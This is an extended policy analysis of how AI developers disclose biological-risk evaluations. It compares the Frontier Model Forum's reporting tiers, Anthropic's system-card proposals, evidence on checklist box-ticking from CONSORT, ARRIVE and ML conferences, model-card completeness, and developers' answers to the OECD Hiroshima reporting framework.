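A developer may keep its test settings out of a public database to protect its business, but it may also worry about helping an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, focuses on this danger to the public and sorts information about biological tests by who should see it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year, so the tiers reflect the thinking of most large American developers at the time.

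Many in the industry also believe that testing methods change too fast for a fixed reporting format. They want the rules to name the topics a report must cover and let each developer decide how to present them and which details to withhold.

### What each group of readers would see

| Readers | Information from a biological evaluation |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators calculated the results, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
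| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation, which the Forum calls "model enhancements" |
| The developer and a few others who need the information to act, such as the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in the model, the data used to train it for biology tests, and private test sets |

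The Forum wants to avoid two kinds of hazard. An information hazard is accurate information that could help someone do damage. An attention hazard arises when a report alerts would-be attackers to a possibility they had not considered. Under the Forum's precautionary scheme, evaluators share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will create neither hazard.

On LabFix, Developer A could publish its score of 51%, the biologists' score of 60%, the biologists' qualifications, and one question with the pathogen's name removed. It would share the exact attack it had in mind and its prompts only with trusted contacts. If its testers found a reliable way past the model's refusals, they would tell only the people who could fix it or guard against it. The Forum would allow wider sharing after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

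The disclosure tier for a piece of information often depends on the results. Evaluators would normally name the model they tested, for example, but not if the results revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit. If a model crosses a capability threshold, they may publish little more than its overall risk level.

Some of the experts the Forum cites want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Righetti's difficulty in checking OpenAI's claim about o1-preview supports their view. On LabFix, with a threshold of 60%, their rule would require more explanation from A than from B, whose model scored 66%.

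### What Anthropic would require in a system card

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), one of the company's two published proposals for disclosure laws, called for the largest developers to publish a system card with each release. The card would summarize the testing procedures, the results and any safeguards the developer needed to add. Developers could redact information that might endanger the public or the model's security, and would update the card after substantially revising the model. Anthropic did not specify which fields the card should contain, and warned against rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". It expected firmer standards to follow once developers and governments agreed on good practice.

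A year later, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the card also describe how the model is meant to behave, how it behaved in practice, and how its release changes earlier risk assessments. The developer would also publish a risk report covering all the models it offers at least every six months. Readers should be able to follow most of its reasoning and reach a conclusion similar to that of someone with access to everything the developer knows.

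The 2026 proposal still leaves the format open, but it gives developers less freedom over redactions. They could redact only what was necessary and would have to state what kind of information they had removed. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted documents and publish a review that assessed whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. The evaluator could not overrule the developer, but the public would learn of any disagreement.

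### Common standards without a common format

Developers can oppose a fixed format and still support standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) supported an international standard for AI testing, provided it included separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's Chinese summary of that article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists planned tasks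 that include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and certifying auditors, but not creating a common format for evaluation results.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company argues that each developer should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

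OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in November 2026 by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

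### The argument in steps

The case for discretion runs roughly as follows:

1. Some details of an evaluation would help an attacker.
2. Evaluation methods are immature and still changing.
3. A fixed reporting format would lock in poor methods.
4. Rules should therefore fix the topics and leave the format open.

The danger from attackers is a reason to limit who can read an answer, but not a reason to let each developer choose its own format. Trusted readers could receive the sensitive parts on a standard form. The EU's Model Documentation Form already combines fixed fields with different access for different readers. The case for leaving the format open therefore depends on the claims that evaluation methods are immature.

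### Which details would help an attacker

Publishing some details would clearly help an attacker. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and a private test set may contain hazardous knowledge. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that LabFix has 200 questions or that fifteen biologists took the test.

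The Forum acknowledges that many experts want developers to publish elicitation details, but restricts them because there was not enough consensus to make them public. It suggests that developers could still disclose the hours they spent on elicitation or general techniques such as tool use. Readers would then know that B's model had help, but perhaps not that B counted the best of five attempts.

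The tiers also mix safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. The Forum gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason to keep training data private, and would restrict some test methods because they belong to the developer. A reader who finds a gap cannot tell which kind of reason applies. Anthropic's proposed rule that developers state the nature of each redaction would solve much of this problem.

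Redaction can also make more information safe to publish. The Forum recommends that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary. Yet Reed and colleagues found that examples of test material were among the items that all three developers in their study reported less well. The danger of publishing these examples probably does not fully explain this, since the developers' own industry body considered redacted examples suitable for the public.

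The usual solution for details that must stay secret is to share them only with a limited group. STREAM's attestation rule depends on this, and the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. However, sharing among developers does not give outsiders an independent check.

Independent readers may not get enough access either. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that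 no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own. Restricted sharing does little to answer critics if the developer alone decides what its trusted readers can see.

### How immature the methods are

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report on capability assessments supports the claim that methods are still changing. The Forum calls it a snapshot of current practice and sets out three approaches that differ in purpose and cost.

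| Approach | What the developer wants to know | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Is the new model no more capable than one already judged safe enough to release? | Days, mostly with automated benchmarks |
| Bottleneck assessment | Does the model have a skill whose absence now holds attackers back? | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns |
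| Threat simulation | How far does the model help people, or get by itself, in a realistic imitation of an attack? | So expensive that developers may not be able to run one for every model |

Trials with human participants provide the most direct evidence about strong models, and a form limited to benchmark scores would leave that evidence out. Requiring such trials for every model, however, would waste money on weak ones. The Forum also reports that there is no agreed way to estimate real-world risk from the results of a threat simulation.

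The Forum is even cautious about preregistration, in which methods and scoring rules are recorded before the test, because evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. STREAM avoids this problem because developers report when they set their threshold but don't have to set it in advance.

Researchers outside the companies also consider the methods immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to multi-agent systems. NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" when it announced its draft guidance.

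But the immaturity of evaluation methods is a stronger argument against prescribing a test than against asking developers to describe the one they used. Readers need that description more when methods vary widely.

Some evaluation methods are also more settled than others. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guidance covers automated benchmarks but excludes agent tests, which raise extra questions about the agent's reliability, the software around it and its isolated test environment. Many of the practices for benchmarks also apply to agent tests. A template could therefore have detailed fields for benchmarks and looser ones for agent tests.

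Developers need consistent methods for the approach in the table that takes the fewest resources. The Forum recommends that developers judging whether a new model is safer than an old one use the same prompting techniques for both and test them at similar stages of development. Outsiders need the same consistency to compare models from two companies.

### Whether a form would freeze them

Whether a mandatory form stays useful depends on what it requires developers to report. Suppose a 2025 law had required every developer to report the percentage of dangerous requests its model refused, using one prompt per request. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in the real world, and called for tests over longer conversations.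 The law would have kept companies spending time on a measure that at least one of them considered inadequate. A requirement to explain how they measured refusals would have remained useful.

A fixed list of fields can miss new concerns. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* cited emerging evidence that safety can deteriorate when people use languages other than English. The cause could be the model or the filters around it, so evaluators need to test each separately. A form written a year earlier might not have had a field for the language of the test.

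Versioned standards can solve this problem by adding fields or removing obsolete ones on a regular schedule. The OECD released version 2.0 of its voluntary reporting framework for AI developers after the first year of use, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The Forum's draft scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards is also versioned. The Forum labelled it version 1.0 and opened it for comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

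New versions of a template make it harder to compare results over time. If developers reported the score on the first attempt at each LabFix question in 2026 and the best of five attempts in 2027, scores would rise even if the models had not improved. Publishing both figures for a year would let readers compare results across the two versions. The Forum's rating scale has a related problem. It measures what an attacker gains over the tools already available, so the same rating will mean something different as those tools improve.

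Versioning also requires someone to make the revisions. The EU has committed to reviewing its Code at least every two years, which is slow if methods become outdated within months. But flexible guidance can also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum promised regular reviews of its reporting tiers, yet its *Publications* page showed no revision by 10 September 2026, almost 18 months after the Forum issued them.

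### Comparing reports when each developer draws the line

The Forum describes its tiers as general guidelines, so two developers can follow them and still publish different details. Developer B could treat its literature search and five attempts as elicitation and share them only with trusted contacts. Another developer might consider the number of attempts part of the score calculation, which belongs in the public tier. The tiers have no item for refusals, so Developer A could mention its 50 refusals among the test's limitations or leave them out.

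The public might then see only that A's model scored 51% and B's scored 66%. Both companies could defend their reports under the guidelines, but readers would not have the facts that explain the gap.

Letting disclosure depend on the results biases public reports, because developers would publish more about models they consider safe and less about models that have crossed a threshold. A researcher using these reports to study elicitation quality would mostly see tests of the less dangerous models, and could not tell whether developers had tested the most dangerous ones as thoroughly.

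Trusted readers could make better comparisons, but only if the same organization received the details from both companies. The Forum lets developers choose among several kinds of recipient, so A might share its methods with a government institute while B shares its own with a private evaluator.

A standards body could reduce these differences by assigning each field to the same tier for every developer. For example, the model version, number of attempts and refusals would always be public, and the exact prompts would go to the same government institute. A developer with a genuine safety concern could still withhold a public item but would have to mark the omission and name the organization that had seen the withheld information.

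## The case against fixed forms: box-ticking

Sceptics of fixed forms expect that developers required to publish the same fields will usually write almost nothing in them. They reason that a developer that wants outsiders to understand its tests will explain them with or without a form, while a reluctant one will give the least informative answer that meets the requirement. The form may then do harm, because an official who sees every field filled in may assume that the testing was sound.

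Critics object to fixed forms for several reasons. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist researchers fill in themselves "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had fabricated results could complete it just as easily. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?*, suspect that completed checklists give the editors and reviewers of medical journals false confidence. *Evaluation Cards* objects that manual forms demand mental effort and that few people have adopted them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critique of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, argues that standard documents draw attention to some risks and people while playing down others.

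These critics write mostly about research papers and public registers, and several would keep the forms and add stronger checks. The case for abolishing forms is harder to make, because it requires showing that readers would learn more from free prose.

### How a weak answer gets through

A fixed form can fail in at least five ways. For each, the table gives a sample form question about LabFix and two answers Developer A might write.

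| Problem | Question on the form | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | How did you check the answer key? | Experts reviewed it in a rigorous process. | Two biologists who had not written the questions checked all 200 answers and corrected 14. |
| "N/A" is always open | What effect did refusals have, if any? | N/A | The model refused 50 of the 200 questions. We counted them as wrong. |
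| Short word limit | What is the test's main limitation? (20 words) | As with any benchmark, results may not fully reflect real-world performance. | Every question describes the failure in words. A novice in a laboratory would first have to notice what went wrong. |
| The list becomes the maximum | What did the model score on LabFix? | 51% | 51%. On a newer test of planning whole experiments, which this form does not list, it matched our biologists. |
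| Completion is easier to check than truth | Did anyone check the automated grader? | Yes | Yes. Two biologists re-marked 40 answers and disagreed with the grader on three. Their marks are attached. |

If a template's question is vague, readers have no grounds for rejecting a vague answer. For example, "a rigorous process" does answer the question about the key, and a company's lawyers may prefer that answer because it would be hard to prove false.

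Every form needs a way to skip questions that don't apply, and developers can use it to skip questions they would rather not answer. CONSORT, the checklist for reporting clinical trials, requires researchers to report who was blinded (kept unaware of which treatment each patient received), "if done". Blanco and colleagues think "if done" may lead researchers to say nothing when nobody was blinded, and recommend deleting it. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) describes a similar problem in the few animal studies that came with a completed checklist, where researchers had marked some information about the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant" or left it out.

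There may also be no penalty for skipping a question. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports on a compulsory checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used in 2019. The conference seemed to accept papers more often if their authors had answered "NA" to certain questions about figures and tables. This may have an innocent explanation, such as that some good papers were theoretical and had no experiments to plot.

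Both answers to the 20-word question fit the limit, but the company could paste the weak one into the form for any of its tests within seconds. Writing the useful one requires someone who knows LabFix to decide which weakness matters most.

The fourth problem is that a form may discourage developers from reporting anything beyond its list. This is the hardest problem to demonstrate, because nobody can see what a developer would have volunteered without the form. Busy staff could plausibly complete the list and stop there, particularly if a lawyer has to approve anything extra.

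Even a useful answer may be false, and the form alone can't show whether it is. A program can quickly count the empty fields in thirty reports, but if a report says that two biologists re-marked 40 answers, somebody has to look at the marks to check. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for companies to be more open about testing. A sceptic could object that Volkswagen could have entered its manipulated figures in any form.

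### Seventy thousand answers from one conference

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) is the largest recent study of box-ticking. It analysed 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers accepted by EMNLP, a major conference on language processing that published the completed checklists in 2025. Authors answer each of the checklist's 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A". For most questions, they must identify the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and give a reason if they answer "no".

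Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 of these reasons from the main part of the conference. Authors had left 213 blank and written ten words or fewer in another 721, so about 45% were empty or very short. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a crude measure, because ten words can be enough.

The contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. In 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%, though the abstract gives 6%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to its follow-up. For example, an author might say they had not used or created any data or software, then say they had documented it.

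Some of the "yes" answers were also doubtful. One checklist pointed more than 40 times to fewer than five sections of the paper. Some authors claimed to have discussed the potential risks of their work but cited a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao didn't systematically check whether the cited sections answered the questions, so the share of false "yes" answers is unknown.

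By the researchers' count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks. The researchers consider this unacceptable in any paper, though some narrow technical work may have little to report. As far as the researchers know, the authors knew that the conference would publish their answers. If so, that knowledge did not prevent blank or contradictory answers.

Earlier results were more mixed. When NeurIPS asked in 2019 whether the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating a paper, only 34% of the responses were positive. But *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that when a checklist prompted authors, more than 75% of submissions to the NeurIPS programme included material for reproducing the results. Papers with higher checklist scores also received higher marks from reviewers for reproducibility. The same paper notes that most research of this kind measures how well authors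 report their work and seldom tests whether anyone can repeat it.

Authors may also have learned which answer reviewers prefer. Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson and colleagues' 2023 study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Good papers may have more to report, but the correlation gives authors a reason to tick "yes". Some authors gave the same answer to every question.

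Free prose has a poor record too. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites an older survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two AI conferences. None of the papers documented everything another researcher would need to reproduce the work, and the typical paper documented only 20–30% of what was needed. Even a carelessly completed checklist could improve on that.

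### What developers leave out of model cards

Developers don't have to complete the model cards on Hugging Face, so these cards show what happens when a template is optional. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to look for standard sections in 32,111 cards collected in October 2022. They found that 74.3% of the cards described training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. Their topic analysis found performance figures in just 26.9% of the evaluation sections.

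*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) compared headings with the text beneath them in a sample of 378 cards. On average across section types, 17.4% of sections had suitable content, 8.8% were present but empty, 2.3% had text that did not match the heading, and the rest were missing. About 12% of the sections with any text therefore had the wrong kind. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected 4,829 cards written by people and found that most were incomplete and some were slightly altered copies of other cards.

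More recent cards have similar gaps. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards in 2025. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings.

Even the best-kept cards have blanks. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer selected 48 long cards for popular models and rearranged their contents under the original template's headings. All 48 described the type of model and its intended uses, but 44 had nothing on results for combined groups, such as older women. Mitchell and her colleagues designed the model card largely to bring out such results.

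Developers therefore tend to report what they already have on file and omit anything that would take new work or might embarrass them. A sceptic would say the template failed to change this. Its defenders could reply that readers can see the 44 blanks only because the template has a heading for those results.

### Forms that software fills in

Developers can now complete a form without writing the text themselves. In Liang and colleagues' data, only 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those matched the standard text that two tools for building models insert automatically. Liang and colleagues welcomed this, because the tools track carbon emissions and make developers more aware of their models' impact.

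It is riskier to let a language model write the whole card. NVIDIA, the chip company, describes one such system in *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit* (2026), and presents it partly as a response to laws such as the EU AI Act. The software reads a model's code, settings and documentation, then fills in a card covering subjects such as bias, privacy and safety, usually in about a minute. In NVIDIA's own tests on other companies' models, it completed 91% of the fields, and 76% of the completed fields were correct. (A table on the same page gives about 89% and 80% for those models.)

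If a developer completed 91% of the fields on a 100-field form and 76% of those answers were accurate, the form would have about 69 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and nine blanks. A regulator who counted only completed fields would score it 91 out of 100 and could not tell which 22 answers were wrong.

When NVIDIA removed the documentation and left only code and settings, completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The 28% isn't directly comparable with the 76%, which covers completed fields, because it covers fields that NVIDIA could verify, possibly including some the software had left blank. If NVIDIA counted blanks as errors and the software completed verifiable fields at the average rate, a little under half of the completed answers would have been right. The software evidently filled in many wrong answers, although NVIDIA states that it marks missing information as "not found" instead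 of guessing.

Toma and colleagues had better results with a similar system, which they tested on their 48 models. They asked two language models to check every section against the files it cited, and a third to settle disagreements. The language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and between one and three faulty sections in each of the other 22. The faulty sections made up about 2% of all sections. Nobody confirmed these findings by hand.

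About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% or so were plausible guesses. In one case, the software inferred from a model's name that it specialized in a particular language. A check for completeness would pass such an answer because it looks like any other.

This kind of software could save developers work on facts they have already recorded, such as the number of parameters. But it cannot determine from the code why Developer A chose a threshold of 60%. If it supplies a likely reason anyway, the card will look as though someone at the company had considered the question.

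### What happened when medical journals adopted CONSORT

CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM, has a much longer record than any AI template. Medical researchers published the first version in 1996 and have revised it several times. Hundreds of journals endorse it, though endorsement can range from a line in the author instructions to a compulsory checklist.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level.

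Some of the gains were large and concerned important details. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain properly how researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would receive, and 59% more likely to explain how they had produced the random sequence. They described the treatments themselves no better or worse than reports in other journals did. Other evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, or trials before and after its publication. Across all three kinds of comparison, 69 of 81 pooled results favoured CONSORT.

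Turner and colleagues still judged reporting to be "sub-optimal" overall. None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, so better journals may have been more likely to endorse the CONSORT checklist. Three members of the review team also led the CONSORT group. The team could not find out how many journals enforced the checklist, and suspected that weak enforcement had limited its effect.

Later studies found large gaps in reporting. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* (2023) examined 127 reports from the first year of such publications and found that they met an average of 52.4% of the CONSORT requirements. Almost all stated their objectives, but only four adequately described who carried out the randomization and how.

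CONSORT also has a standard diagram of how many patients entered and left a trial. *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* (2024) found it in 76.6% of reports, but only 55% gave all the patient numbers and reasons for exclusion that the reviewers looked for. At least a fifth of the reports therefore included the diagram but left out some of this information.

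Blanco and colleagues compared completed CONSORT checklists with the published papers for 12 randomly chosen trials. In six cases, the researchers had used the general checklist even though a version existed for their type of trial. Of the other six, only one matched its paper on every item compared. Twelve trials are too few for a reliable percentage, but the mismatches had passed review at journals that required the checklist and published it with the paper.

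The best experimental evidence comes from ARRIVE, a similar checklist for animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the checklist and give the page where they addressed each item. Trained assessors then graded the accepted papers without knowing which group each belonged to.

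No paper in either group met every requirement. That was a demanding target, but the results for individual items were also poor. Only one of the 38 items improved. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Nobody at the journal had compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

The trial is strong evidence that asking for a form achieves little if nobody checks it, but it doesn't show whether an enforced form would achieve more. Hair and colleagues mention recent findings that reporting improved significantly at ten Nature journals, compared with similar journals, after authors had to complete a checklist with their first revision.

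The AI templates are more like the PLOS ONE experiment than the Nature policy, because developers don't have to use STREAM and no editor can hold back a model until its report is complete.

### The replies, and which ones anyone has tested

Defenders of templates have four main replies to these objections. One is that templates can ask concrete questions, as STREAM does to keep out empty answers. No experiment appears to have tested this by giving developers vague and concrete versions of the same question. At EMNLP, authors answered "yes" more often to questions about experimental settings than to the one about risks, and they gave fuller reasons when they answered "no". But researchers usually record their settings anyway, so the wording of the questions may not explain the difference. The COVID-19 trials show that concrete questions can also go unanswered.

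A second reply is to require examples, because a developer can't substitute a stock phrase for a real test question and its answer. A developer could still choose a flattering example, which the EU safety chapter tries to prevent by requiring random samples. Nobody seems to have measured whether either rule improves the rest of a report.

A template can include an open question about limitations to discourage authors from reporting only what the listed fields require. The evidence on such questions is observational and not encouraging. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as saying the model was not intended for production. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations but have not tested it. A minimum would rule out "Not applicable to our work", but an author could still pad that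 answer to fifteen words.

They also suggest that the online form disable follow-up questions after a "no". This would prevent the contradictions they found, but an author who answered the first question carelessly would skip the rest.

The remaining reply is to have outsiders score the answers, and researchers have begun testing tools for this. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS in which a language model compared each checklist answer with the paper, listed discrepancies and suggested improvements. The assistant could alert an author that a paper lacked the error bars its checklist promised, but it could not determine whether error bars came from real experiments, an objection raised in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*.

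*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a newer system meant to close that gap. Authors fill in a checklist, listing every figure and table in the main text and declaring which results their code should reproduce. An AI agent then runs the code where it can, compares the output with the published results, and drafts questions for the authors about any problems. Because the agent tests the claims directly, it can catch a false "yes" on the checklist.

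The method requires access to dangerous capability evaluations, which outsiders rarely have. To repeat Developer A's LabFix test, an auditor would need all 200 questions, the grader, and the version of the model that A tested. The auditor could learn from a completed form which of these to request, but A would still have to provide them.

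## One questionnaire answered by many developers: the Hiroshima reporting framework

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have publicly answered the same questions about how they test AI. The questions come from the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) governments began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has run the framework since February 2025. The OECD said in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that companies could now offer "transparent, comparable information" about how they manage risk. The companies describe their testing at length, but their answers contain very little that a reader could compare.

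### Who wrote the questions

In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. In 2024 it asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were applying the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and took comments from industry, academics and civil society. The OECD says Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the framework, so several of the companies that would answer the questions had helped shape them.

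The original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying and evaluating risks, managing risks and security, public reporting, company governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. Companies answer almost every question in their own words, at any length.

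In the questions about testing, companies describe how they identify and evaluate risks (question 1b), how they test a model or system before it leaves development (1c), which metrics they use and "with what caveats" (1e), and how test results affect what they do next (2b). Question 3a asks whether their public documents include evaluation results, but no question asks for the results themselves.

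### What the OECD checks

Companies submit their answers online and confirm that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the submission in full.

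The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting against its answers. OECD staff don't check the answers, so someone else would have to notice the problem first.

### Four answers about testing

Question 1c is the most useful for comparing developers, because it asks how they decide that a model or system is fit to move beyond development. The table gives a reading of the answers to 1c in four submissions from April 2025: OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and the reports of the same title by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It does not cover the documents those answers refer to.

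| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length | 330 words | 20 words | 410 words | 530 words |
| What the company describes as testing | Red-teaming by people and software; tests by outside groups | No description | Evaluations for known risks; red-teaming for known and unknown ones; checks on finished applications | Red-teaming to find risks; automated measurement to evaluate them |
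| Figures | For GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red-teamers, 45 languages and 29 countries | None | None | For its red-teaming tool, over 2,000 stars and 200 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Test scores | None | None | None | None |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | None |
| Documents it refers to | Two system cards and a page on its network of red-teamers | Its Transparency Hub, a section of its website | None by name | A paper on automated measurement |

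The companies interpreted "evaluation" differently. Google and Microsoft distinguished it from red-teaming. OpenAI's answer to question 1c was mostly about red-teaming, perhaps because the question gives that as its example. OpenAI mentioned its evaluations of chemical, biological, cyber and autonomous abilities under question 1b instead, so a reader who compared only the answers to 1c could conclude that it did not run them.

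The few figures measure effort or popularity. More than 100 people tested GPT-4o, but the answer does not include the number of serious problems they found. Microsoft's figures show that other developers liked its software, which has little to do with whether Microsoft's own models were ready for release.

Anthropic answers with a single sentence referring readers to its Transparency Hub, and 36 of its 39 answers do the same in whole or in part. In July 2026, the relevant page, *Voluntary Commitments*, described tests for deception and misuse and named three outside evaluators. In 2025, another of Anthropic's references led to a link to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shortest answers may have led to more evidence than the longest. But readers have to search documents that Anthropic designed, which removes much of the advantage of a common questionnaire. Anthropic can also change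 its website without changing the date on its submission.

Thresholds appear elsewhere in three of the submissions, but without test scores. At OpenAI, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. Microsoft also rates models as high or critical risk, but in its answer both ratings lead to further review and safeguards before release. Google has "Critical Capability Levels", and an "alert threshold" that warns when a model may reach one of them before the next round of tests. The three companies therefore use "critical" differently, with OpenAI attaching it to a condition for further development, Microsoft to a condition for release, and Google to a whole set of thresholds.

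Some other questions produced more comparable answers. Question 1d asks whether the organization uses incident reports to help identify risks. All four companies answered "yes", so their answers are comparable but do not distinguish the companies.

The question about metrics and their caveats worked better. Microsoft wrote that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. OpenAI warned that risk scores may need to be validated again as a system changes. Google described its benchmarks and its rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, but named no specific weakness in its metrics. Readers can notice this omission because caveats were part of the question.

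Open questions can also draw out details that a short form might miss. Asked about outside experts, Google said that some groups testing Gemini 1.5 worked on it full-time, while others spent one or two days a week on it. That difference could affect how many problems they found. The other three companies gave no such figures in their answers.

### The first round as a whole

The OECD published its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It presents "preliminary insights" from 20 organizations. (A later page, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number as 25, which is how many eventually filed in the first round.)

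OECD (2025) reported in a press release about the analysis that many organizations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools for studying how models behave. It also found differences between the larger technology firms and other organizations. In a separate summary, OECD called approaches to identifying and evaluating risk "as diverse as the areas of concern", though broadly in line with existing frameworks.

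These findings are a useful record of what companies say they do. They are weaker evidence that testing has improved, because they rest on unverified descriptions by organizations that chose to take part. A well-written answer could make ordinary testing look more sophisticated than careful testing that is described only briefly.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest independent assessment. The team, from the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other organizations, read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework.

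They found that submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third answered some questions by referring to earlier answers. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as AI users, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which perspective it wanted.

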